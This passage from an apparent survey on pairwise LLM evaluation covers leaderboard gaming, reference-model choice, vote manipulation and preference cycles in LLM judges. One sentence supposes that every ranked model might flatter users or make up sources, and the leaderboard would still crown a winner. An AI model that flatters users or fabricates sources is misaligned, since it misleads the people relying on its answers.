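Leaderboard scores have another problem when developers can choose which model to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million Chatbot Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

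They also warn that the version on the public leaderboard may not be the one customers can use, and cite the controversy over Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models. A win rate applies only to the exact system that users voted on, so if the public gets a different version, the score doesn't even show how that version would rank.

Arena disputed much of the analysis in a published reply. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. It also rejected the suggestion that private testing could add 100 points to a score, arguing that the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models at once, it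 would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. If 50 equally good variants each get 3,000 votes, a third of them ties, the luckiest variant will score about 12 points too high on average. With 27 variants, it will score about 10 points too high. Luck alone therefore can't explain a 100-point lead, although 10 points is still more than the gap between some neighbouring models.

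But the variants may not be equally good at winning votes. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements, and that helping providers find their best model is good. Singh and colleagues suspect that providers are fitting their models to the site. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

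Settling that dispute would show how far to trust the ranking, but not whether any of the 27 variants was safe. If all of them had flattered users, or all had made up sources, voters would still have picked a favourite, and it could have led the others by a wide and genuine margin.

### When a ranking is enough

In its reply, Arena also defends comparative scores in general, arguing that a good benchmark "should help people find the best model". On this view, a ranking doesn't need to show how good each model is in absolute terms, because its purpose is to help people choose between them.

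The defence is right for some choices. Suppose a company must use either A or B to handle a million prompts like those in the test. Choosing B prevents 10,000 harmful answers whether the harm rates are 2% for A and 1% for B, or 60% and 59%. The choice depends on this difference, which the win rate measures exactly if the judge follows the simple rule. But B would still give 10,000 harmful answers in the first case and 590,000 in the second. If the company can also decide to use neither model, it needs to know which case it is in.

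A ranking is therefore enough when someone is going to use one of the models anyway, or when every model has already passed a separate test for the required level of safety or usefulness. For example, a developer can use a ranking to choose among versions that have all passed the same safety tests. A person who wants help with informal writing can also rely on one, because they can read each answer before using it and discard the bad ones. A ranking is not enough for a hospital deciding whether to let patients consult a chatbot, or for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

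The judges must also compare answers on the quality that matters for the choice. If they pick the more helpful answer, even a perfectly accurate ranking won't show which model is less harmful.

Rankings based on votes from an open site may also be unreliable. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in a public set of about 55,000 with random ones, to imitate visitors who don't care which answer wins. Two of the three models they tracked moved by five places. When 10% of the votes instead came from people trying to promote a given model, the three models rose by four, nine and seven places. These models were rarely sampled, so their ranks were easier to shift than those of a model with tens of thousands of votes.

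Careful judges may also disagree. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students rate essays by different models on open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but they agreed little, sometimes less than chance would produce. The researchers don't regard such votes as mere noise. If good judges can't settle which answer is better, the models may perform about equally well on that kind of question, or about equally badly, and the votes look the same in both cases.

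Even for an ordinary purchase, a company weighing price needs to know how good the models are, not only which is better. Gemini 3.8 Flash is cheaper than Gemini 4 Argon and trails it only narrowly on the Text Arena. If both models do the company's work correctly 95% of the time, Flash is probably a bargain. If both get most of the work wrong, the company would waste its money on either, and it can find that out only by checking the work.

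## How much does the choice of reference model change the result?

Benchmarks use a single reference model because a round-robin of 22 models on 750 prompts would take 173,250 comparisons instead of 15,750.

When evaluators compare each model only with a reference model, they get no direct evidence about how the other models compare with each other. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with the reference model and B wins 55%, they infer that A is better than B, although no judge has compared the two. Circular preferences can make this inference wrong. Even without circular preferences, the inference depends on two win rates, each with its own sampling error, and the strength of the reference model affects how much those errors matter.

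### The same gap against a stronger reference

Suppose model A leads model B by 100 Elo points. If the reference model is as strong as B, B's expected win rate is 50% and A's is 64%. If the reference model is 400 points stronger than B, and therefore 300 points stronger than A, B's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, and A's is 1/(1 + 10^0.75), or 15%. Changing the reference model shrinks the gap between their win rates from 14 percentage points to 6.

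The last column of the table shows roughly how many prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, if the two models' results are independent.

| Reference model's lead over B | B's win rate | A's win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 64% | 190 |
| 400 points | 9% | 15% | 460 |
| 800 points | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3,700 |

Sampling error also shrinks as a win rate approaches zero, so the second row needs only 2.4 times as many prompts as the first, rather than more than five times as many. By 800 points, the smaller error no longer helps much. Evaluators call the problem saturation, meaning that the reference model wins so often that very different models get similar scores.

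A weak reference model causes the same problem at the other end of the scale. In the first version of AlpacaEval, where the reference model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% and Anthropic's Claude 88.4%. This difference of 6.9 percentage points corresponds to about 170 Elo points. Against a reference model as strong as Claude, the same Elo difference would have produced win rates of 73% for GPT-4 and 50% for Claude.

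### Twenty-two references on the same prompts

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of reference model matters. They ran 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, of which 500 are difficult requests from real users and 250 are creative writing tasks. Five language models each judged every pair of models on every prompt, making about 866,000 comparisons in total. The researchers could then treat any of the 22 models as the reference, rank the models using only its comparisons, and check that ranking against the one based on all the comparisons.

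Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, τ with the round-robin ranking ranged from .957 when Google's Gemma 3 27B was the reference model to .818 when OpenAI's o3 was. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so 5 pairs were in a different order from the round-robin ranking with Gemma as the reference, and 21 were with o3.

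The researchers also compared each ranking with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. For each judge, the table gives the highest τ for any reference model, followed by the τ for o3.

| Judge | Round-robin: best reference | Round-robin: o3 | Human ranking: best reference | Human ranking: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | .957 | .818 | .581 | .324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .948 | .662 | .590 | .305 |
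| GPT-OSS 20B | .957 | .766 | .495 | .200 |
| Qwen3 235B | .965 | .801 | .505 | .295 |
| Qwen3 8B | .965 | .818 | .419 | .257 |

With every judge, o3 was the worst reference model on both measures. It was also the strongest model in the set, according to DeepSeek-v3. The weakest models also made poor references, and those in the middle generally made the best ones. In a smaller test on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 older models, using Falcon 40B as the reference put 11 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order, while using Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B put one pair in the wrong order.

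Choosing a reference model deserves about as much care as choosing a judge. Averaged over all 22 reference models, agreement with the human ranking was .343 for the worst judge and .510 for the best, a difference of .17. With the judge held fixed, replacing o3 with the best reference model raised agreement by .16 to .30.

Matching the round-robin is a demanding test of consistency but not of accuracy, because the same judge produces both rankings. If the judge prefers long answers, a ranking made with a good reference model will reflect that preference too. Gemma was the best reference model for matching DeepSeek-v3's round-robin, but Qwen3 32B was the best for matching the human ranking. All five judges were open models, so the size of the effect could differ for the commercial judges that many benchmarks use.

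### Prompts that separate two models

o3 did so badly as a reference model because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On each of those prompts, a record of only wins and losses gives all 21 other models a loss, so it can't show which of them is better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference model. With o3 as the reference model, 45% of prompts were informative for the average pair of models. With o3 Mini, the best reference model on this measure, it was 61%. Although o3 beat every other model on two-thirds of the prompts, two models could still get different verdicts on those prompts because the judges used a five-step scale, so one could lose slightly and the other clearly.

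Without those degrees, the share would be much lower. Suppose a fraction q of the models beat the reference model on a prompt, and the judge never calls a tie. Two models chosen at random get different verdicts only if one beats the reference model and the other doesn't, which has a probability of about 2q(1 − q). This probability is at most 50%, when q is one half. If a strong reference model loses to a tenth of the models, the probability is 18%.

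The researchers then worked out how many prompts a benchmark needs to show that one model is better than another. Their sign test ignores every prompt on which the two models get the same verdict. If the stronger model gets the better verdict on 55% of the remaining prompts, the benchmark needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of a significant result. Dividing 617 by the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ gives the total number of prompts needed.

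| Share of informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as reference | Total with o3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is too few to detect the edge in the table's first row, even with the most informative reference model. With an average reference model, a test that also uses the size of each win would need about 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. For bigger differences, 750 prompts are plenty. By the same calculation, the smallest edge that 750 prompts can reliably detect is about 56% with o3 Mini and 57% with o3. So for a single pair of models, a poor reference model matters less than the totals in the table suggest. The effect is more visible in a ranking, where many pairs are close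 and each one can end up in the wrong order.

Using more prompts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At around 600 prompts, the rankings from an average reference model agreed with the human ranking about as well as the round-robin did, but those from o3 agreed with it much less. Evaluators can spot a bad reference model with a small trial. With only 10 prompts, estimates of informativeness based on at least three models correlated above .86 with the full results, and the strongest and weakest models consistently ranked among the least informative.

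Their advice depends on the purpose of the test. A developer testing whether a new training method improves on an old one should compare those two models directly and draw no conclusions about other pairs. With three models, testing every pair takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside reference model. For a leaderboard of many models, they recommend running a small trial, choosing a reference model from the middle of the ranking, and publishing that model's informativeness along with the scores.

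### Human voters and several references

Using a single reference model also changes rankings when people are the judges. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) used a public set of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. For each of the 10 models with the most votes, they kept only the votes that involved it, ranked the other models by their win rates against it, and compared that ranking with Arena's own. The highest τ was .583, with Claude Instant 1 as the reference model, and the lowest was .399, with a preview of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval uses as its reference model.

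Some of this disagreement is sampling error. The 10 models had about 4,900 votes each on average, or fewer than 80 per opponent, so a typical win rate has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. But GPT-4 Turbo had more votes than any of the other nine, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain why it came last. It was the best of the 10 for ranking models in the top quarter, its own quarter, but did poorly on weaker models.

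The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated AlpacaEval with 20 different reference models and 46 models to rank. Reference models from the top three quarters of the list produced rankings that agreed with Arena's almost equally well, with average τ values between .742 and .752. Those from the bottom quarter averaged .705. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no clear rule for choosing a reference model, in contrast to the advice to pick one from the middle. However, most of the evidence for a middling reference model concerns how well it reproduces a judge's own round-robin, while the AlpacaEval test measured agreement with people. Disagreement between the judge and the voters could hide much of the improvement from a better reference model.

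No reference model in the AlpacaEval test was good at separating similar models. AlpacaEval's standard scores, which adjust for the length of answers, had a τ of .869 with Arena's ranking overall. For pairs of models less than 2 percentage points apart, τ was only .196, meaning that the benchmark put about 60% of them in the same order as Arena. Xu and colleagues point out that research papers often report improvements of about this size. Much of the problem is that the benchmark has only 805 prompts. This gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of almost 1.8 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be chance whatever the reference model.

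Using several reference models helps, but it requires more comparisons. WildBench, another benchmark with language-model judges, averages the scores from three reference models of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. The choice of reference model can change which of two models ranks higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 3 points higher than a January 2024 version of GPT-4 against Haiku, but about 1 point lower against Llama.

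For pairs of models less than 2 points apart, the average of WildBench's three scores had a τ of .455 with Arena's ranking, while the separate scores had τs of −.333, 0 and −.429. WildBench's 21 models included few such pairs, so these figures are rough. The average also used three times as many comparisons as each score. When Xu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons on AlpacaEval constant by drawing one reference model at random for each prompt, the results did not consistently improve.

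### A reference that always refuses

The same reference model can be very hard to beat on harmlessness and very easy to beat on helpfulness, or the reverse. The clearest example is a model that refuses every request. Kundu and colleagues used something close to this when they gave a canned refusal a score of zero.

If judges call a tie unless exactly one answer is harmful, the win rate depends only on the gap between the two models' harm rates. A reference model that refuses every prompt is never harmful, so no model can score above 50% against it. A model that is harmful on 1% of prompts scores 49.5%, and one that is harmful on 10% scores 45%. On helpfulness, almost any model beats this reference. If judges prefer any genuine attempt to a refusal, a model that solves 60% of its tasks and one that solves 95% both have a win rate of 100%.

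Developers could therefore make a model look safer by choosing a more harmful reference model. Under the same rule, the model with a 10% harm rate has a win rate of 45% against constant refusals but 72% against Alpaca-7B, which Dai and colleagues found harmful on 53% of their prompts. A published harmlessness win rate should come with the reference model's harm rate and refusal rate so that readers can tell what kind of behavior the model was compared with.

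If the reference model never gives a harmful answer, readers can use this rule to work out the absolute harm rate, which is 1 − 2w for a win rate of w. But the judge is then only labelling each answer as harmful or harmless, which it could do without a second answer to compare. The calculation fails if the judge follows Anthropic's later instruction to penalise evasive answers.

Changing the reference model can't make up for prompts that are too easy. If one model is harmful on 1% of prompts and another on 2%, and they fail independently, the simple rule gives them different verdicts on only about 3% of prompts, whatever the reference model does. The safer model does better on about two-thirds of these. Detecting this difference takes around 60 informative prompts, or roughly 2,000 prompts in all. Fewer would be needed if the set included more prompts that often provoke harmful responses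 from both models.

General benchmarks with a reference model don't attempt to measure the risks a model could cause. AlpacaEval's documentation gives this as one reason not to use the benchmark to decide whether to release a model.

### Replacing an ageing reference

A reference model chosen from the middle of the list falls towards the bottom as developers release better models, and the newest models' win rates bunch near 100%. Replacing the reference model spreads the win rates out again, but the new ones aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

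AlpacaEval changed its reference model from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo on 3 January 2024 to make the benchmark harder and better reflect the state of the art. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, had a win rate of 70.4% under the old version. Xu and colleagues list it at 5.8%, apparently under the new version, which compares its answers with those of a much stronger model.

There isn't a simple conversion between the two series either. If only the reference model had changed and Bradley-Terry strengths added up perfectly, every model would have dropped by the same number of Elo points. Vicuna's two win rates imply a drop of about 630 points. GPT-4's fall from 95.3% to 22.1% implies a drop of about 740 points, assuming that both tables refer to its March 2023 version. But on the same day, AlpacaEval also changed the judge from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo and began to average the judge's probabilities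 instead of counting wins. Nobody can tell from the scores how much each change contributed to the difference between the two drops.

Two months later, AlpacaEval changed its default score again to adjust for length. Judges had favoured longer answers so strongly that the reference model's own win rate, 50% by definition, rose to 64% when its prompt asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 23% when the prompt asked it to be concise. The reference is therefore a fixed set of answers that depends on the prompt as well as the model. If AlpacaEval had stored GPT-4 Turbo's more detailed answers, other models would have scored lower against the same reference model. The formula that adjusts for length can also estimate a model's win rate against other reference models without running those comparisons.

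According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's reference page, the official leaderboard has not changed since 27 December 2024 and includes none of the leading models from 2025 or 2026. Developers can't extend it with scores they calculate using a newer judge, such as the GPT-4.1 option added in August 2025.

Arena-Hard also changed its reference model. Its first version, which LMSYS built by filtering 200,000 Chatbot Arena requests down to 500 prompts, used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists scores for 72 models on those prompts, with OpenAI's o1-mini first at 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts, and NeMo Skills, NVIDIA's collection of evaluation tools, runs it with o3-mini as the reference model. O3-mini was a good choice for the 22 models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested, but it will also become outdated. A score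 of 50% meant matching GPT-4 on the first version but means matching o3-mini on the second, which also uses different prompts.

To connect an old series of results with a new one, evaluators can score the same models against both reference models, using the same prompts and judge, and estimate the gap between the two references. The estimate is less accurate if they wait so long to replace the old reference model that the new one almost always beats it. The drops of 630 and 740 points suggest that GPT-4 Turbo would have beaten text-davinci-003 in about 98% of comparisons, so a direct estimate of the gap would have depended on the fewer than two dozen of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts where text-davinci-003 won. Evaluators who replace the reference model sooner can measure each gap more accurately, although the errors still add up over many replacements.

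## What happens when preferences run in circles?

Ranking assistants requires assuming that if judges prefer A to B and B to C, they will also prefer A to C. Preferences that break this rule are intransitive. Hard intransitivity is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no order of the three fits all the results. In soft intransitivity, the winners do form an order, but no set of strengths reproduces all the win rates. In the earlier example, two win rates of 60% led to a prediction of 69% for A against C. If the actual rate were 80% or 55%, A would still rank first, but no three strengths would fit all three rates.

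### A cycle without an inconsistent verdict

Preferences can run in circles even when the judge isn't confused. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of request, and the judge ranks the assistants in a fixed order for each kind.

| Kind of request | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | A | B | C |
| Medical questions | B | C | A |
| Letters | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on programming and letters, B beats C on programming and medical questions, and C beats A on medical questions and letters. Each model wins two-thirds of its comparisons with the next, a lead of 120 Elo points, even though the judge is consistent on every single prompt. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea back to Ramon Llull's work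 on church elections in the thirteenth century.

A Bradley-Terry fit hides this cycle completely. Maximum likelihood estimation sets the strengths so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With 300 votes on each pair, every model wins 200 votes against one rival and 100 against the other, for a total of 300. Equal strengths give the same total, with 150 predicted wins against each rival, and no other strengths match all three models' totals. All three models therefore get the same score, and the fit predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the favored model in each pair actually wins 67% of the votes. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the confidence intervals but leave the scores tied.

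Comparing every model with a single reference model gives a clear ranking, but the ranking depends on which model is the reference. With A as the reference, the order is C, A, B. With B it is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A. The mix of prompts also affects the ranking. If half of the prompts were about programming and a quarter were of each of the other two kinds, A would beat B 75% of the time, B would beat C 75% of the time, and A and C would tie. The Bradley-Terry order would then be A, B, C.

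### Cycles on AlpacaEval's prompts

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, using GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

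The table shows how often the verdicts on three models broke transitivity. The columns that count ties include patterns such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C. The other columns have no tie band, so almost all the violations in them are true cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, counting ties | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie band |
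|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps throughout | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Second and third close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| First and second close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

True cycles were therefore rare with either judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo's much higher rates in the third column mostly reflect ties. The order of the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96% of prompts, and averaging the two orders turned many of those verdicts into ties.

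Position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular place, also accompanied nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's violations. For the three closest models, its verdicts on all three pairs stayed the same on 217 prompts when the order of the answers changed. Only one of the 68 violations occurred on those prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is an important cause but not the only one. For these three models, the evidence for other causes is that single prompt. It is also uncertain whether position bias is an important cause, because answers of similar quality make a judge more likely both to change its verdict with the order and to produce a cycle.

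Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before choosing made its verdicts less sensitive to order, raising the number of consistent prompts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of violations from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist without the reasoning step lowered violations from 68 to 64, a difference too small to mean much.

When the researchers averaged over all the prompts, they found no cycle in any of the 1,140 sets of three that can be formed from the 20 models. They then imitated a cheaper test, with one call and a random order for each comparison. This time they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

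The averaged win rates did show soft intransitivity. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are equally strong, as the first result implies, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%, a lead of 164 Elo points instead of 131. If the three win rates were independent, this difference of 4 percentage points would be about 1.5 standard errors. The true standard error is probably smaller because all three use the same prompts, but this one example doesn't prove much.

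A statistical method called the Hodge decomposition separates the part of the results that fits a ranking from the part that runs in a circle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds on this method. In the example with three kinds of request, the results are entirely circular. Here, the circular part is only about 11 Elo points per pair. A least-squares ranking would predict win rates of 52%, 69% and 71%, compared with the observed 50%, 68% and 72%.

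Averaging alone can also create soft intransitivity. Suppose three models are equally good on half of the prompts, while on the other half A leads B by 2 units of Bradley-Terry strength and B leads C by 2. Overall, A then wins 69% of comparisons against B, and B wins 69% against C. From those two rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins 83% against C. A actually wins 74%, because it wins only half of the comparisons on the prompts where the models are equally good. Anthropic's researchers suspected in 2022 that gaps between preference-model scores overstate how often people choose the better model, and averaging could be one cause.

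### How much do the rankings change?

Xu and colleagues also ranked the models using each of the 20 in turn as the reference. Only four of the 20 models (20%) kept the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% kept their rank between any two rankings. The researchers take this as evidence that rankings from a single reference are unreliable.

Sampling error could explain much of the movement between rankings. Against AlpacaEval's usual reference, the models' win rates run from 5.8% to 57.5%, so neighbours are about 2.7 percentage points apart on average. The gap between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points if all 1,610 verdicts behind them are independent. If each new reference introduced new errors of this size, sampling error alone would leave about 55% of models in the same place from one ranking to the next, slightly fewer than the 61% observed.

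That estimate probably overstates the error, since the judge gave probabilities rather than wins and losses, and the models answered the same prompts. If the error were half as large, about 94% would keep their places, and chance would explain little. Saturation against very strong or very weak references also makes swaps more likely, even when strengths add up. Evaluators could measure the effect of chance directly by keeping the same reference, drawing new samples of prompts and counting how many ranks change.

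The researchers also ran a round-robin, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all 190 pairings and compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two lists of ranks agree, and the number of pairs ranked in the opposite order to Arena's, calculated from Kendall's τ.

| | Spearman, one reference | Spearman, round-robin | Pairs reversed, one reference | Pairs reversed, round-robin |
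|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for length | 81.4% | 85.4% | 35 | 30 |
| Adjusted for length | 95.0% | 96.4% | 17 | 13 |

With the length adjustment, the round-robin corrected four of 190 pairs. Adjusting for length corrected 18 pairs without any new comparisons. The round-robin also used about ten times as many comparisons, so part of its gain may come from the larger sample rather than from handling intransitive preferences better.

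The team's alternative, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), needs fewer pairings. It borrows from chess tournaments that pair players with similar results. A new model first meets a random opponent, and then repeatedly meets the model closest to it in strength that it hasn't yet faced. A Bradley-Terry model is refitted after each round to estimate the strengths. The number of opponents is the base-2 logarithm of the number of models already on the list, rounded up. Adding a model to a list of 20 therefore takes 5 pairings instead of 20, and building the list of 20 from scratch takes 65 instead of 190.

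SWIM's rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as the full round-robin's did. But SWIM uses Bradley-Terry strengths to choose opponents and leaves most pairs untested, so it would miss most cycles. Evaluators who want to find cycles still need a round-robin, at least on a sample of models.

### How often do newer judges produce cycles?

The judges in that study are now well out of date, and newer measurements range widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the classical method to language models. This method looks at every set of three items. If the three have a consistent order, exactly one of them beats both of the others, whereas in a cycle none does. Evaluators can therefore find the number of cycles by adding up the pairs of rivals that each item beats and subtracting the total from the number of sets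 of three. A judge who flipped coins would produce cycles in 25% of the sets.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested the most recent judges, including GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had older mid-sized models compare summaries of 30 news articles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions. It excludes cases where the first two verdicts can't lead to a cycle, which may make its rates higher than the others'.

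| Study | Judges | Rate of true cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4 nano and mini, Ministral 3, Gemma 3 | 0.0% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence only) | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |

Brocai and Becker treated a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts. This kept most doubtful verdicts out of the cycles, so the zero doesn't mean that the newest judges were fully consistent. When Brocai and Becker counted violations involving ties, the rate was between 3.6% and 29.3%.

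A low cycle rate can also leave many prompts with at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar's judges compared eight summaries of each article, which form 56 sets of three. Llama 3.1 70B's rate was 0.8%. If its cycles fell at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one, and 33% did. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, randomly spread cycles would have affected 90% of articles, but only half had any. In the article with the most cycles, 17 of the 56 sets were cycles, close to the maximum of 20 for eight summaries.

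*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, which is also the hardest to interpret. It is the share of answers that belong to a group connected by a circular chain of preferences, not the share of comparisons that form cycles. The paper counts a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a preference in both directions. So if A beats B, B beats C, and the verdict between A and C changes with the order, all three answers count as intransitive.

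### Are cycles mistakes or real conflicts?

Many violations are neither, because differences too small to notice can add up to one that is noticeable. A person may not taste the difference between one and two grains of sugar in a cup of tea, or between two and three, but will taste it once enough grains are added. Similarly, a judge can reasonably call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, and still prefer A to C. This was the most common violation in Brocai and Becker's study.

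Reversing a verdict between two items of similar strength does little harm to a ranking. In a Bradley-Terry model, a reversal changes the log of the verdict's probability by the gap in strength between the items. With a gap of 0.1, the two possible verdicts have probabilities of 52% and 48%, so a reversal is hardly evidence of anything. With a gap of 3, the probabilities are 95% and 5%.

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts when their order was swapped, and its preferences were intransitive in 27% of sets of three. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers', compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, whose intransitivity rate was about 11%. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the overall intransitivity rate did not significantly predict accuracy, but consistency on pairs that people had ranked far apart did, with a correlation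 of 0.90. Twelve combinations is a small sample, and both datasets come from education rather than from AI assistants' answers.

To test whether cycles are errors, Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as possible until no cycles remained. For one of the four judges, the resulting ranking matched people's order on one more of 28 pairs than a ranking by win rate did. It matched on one fewer for another judge and on the same number for the other two. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles were scattered noise. But removing them would also fail to help if the cycles reflected real conflicts that people share.

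Developers often treat cycles as faulty data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process for training preference models that corrects or down-weights labels when they create cycles that contradict a model aligned with human judgments. When Yu and colleagues removed such labels from a judge's training data, the share of answers in circular groups fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. Agreement with people rose by only 0.6%, so cycles can't have been the main reason the judge and the people disagreed.

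Chawla and colleagues found evidence of real conflict by having seven open models choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, varying the wording and the order. If a model's choices came from a single ranking with random noise, and it chose A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it would choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed.

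For example, in one task models chose whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers then fitted a model that allows several rankings, each accounting for a share of the choices. In most cases, this model predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

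But several consistent rankings don't have to represent several sets of values. The same pattern appeared when models compared the populations of US cities, which have one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B persistently misplaced Denver, which is actually nineteenth, putting it third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the largest one. The experiments also tested models' own choices among jokes, people, cities and isotopes, so they don't show how often such conflicts affect judges of helpfulness or harmlessness.

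Cycles can arise when several criteria are combined by majority vote. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tested for cycles on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by counting one model as better than another if it won on most of the measures used, such as accuracy, running time and length. Cycles appeared in 51 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't show that they are frequent, because a subject counted if any three of six measures produced even one cycle.

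People who use a public leaderboard may also disagree in systematic ways. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. Grouping the votes by language produced a much wider spread of scores than grouping them at random. Grok 4, one of the top five overall, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. They also found that 72% of the votes that picked a winner were cancelled by an opposing vote on the same pair, but this isn't strong evidence of conflict. An ordinary lead of 100 Elo points, with 64 votes against 36, also cancels 72% of votes.

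They also found that five separate rankings could account for over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking under the same standard. Five rankings can meet that standard more easily because each vote needs to fit only one of them. Even two rankings, one the exact reverse of the other, could account for every vote if the scores within each were far enough apart.

Evaluators can distinguish some of these explanations by collecting more data. A cycle that disappears with more votes was probably noise. If a cycle persists overall but disappears within each kind of request, language or criterion, the rankings conflict across those categories, and reporting them separately would preserve information that a single ranking loses.

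Some inconsistency may mean that a person has no settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this about people who rate AI answers. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They did not measure cycles, but the result shows that discarding inconsistent judgments can change which answers count as harmful.

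### Giving reliable judges more weight

When several language models act as judges, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit treats them all as equally reliable. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, add a number d_k for each judge *k*:

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/d_k))

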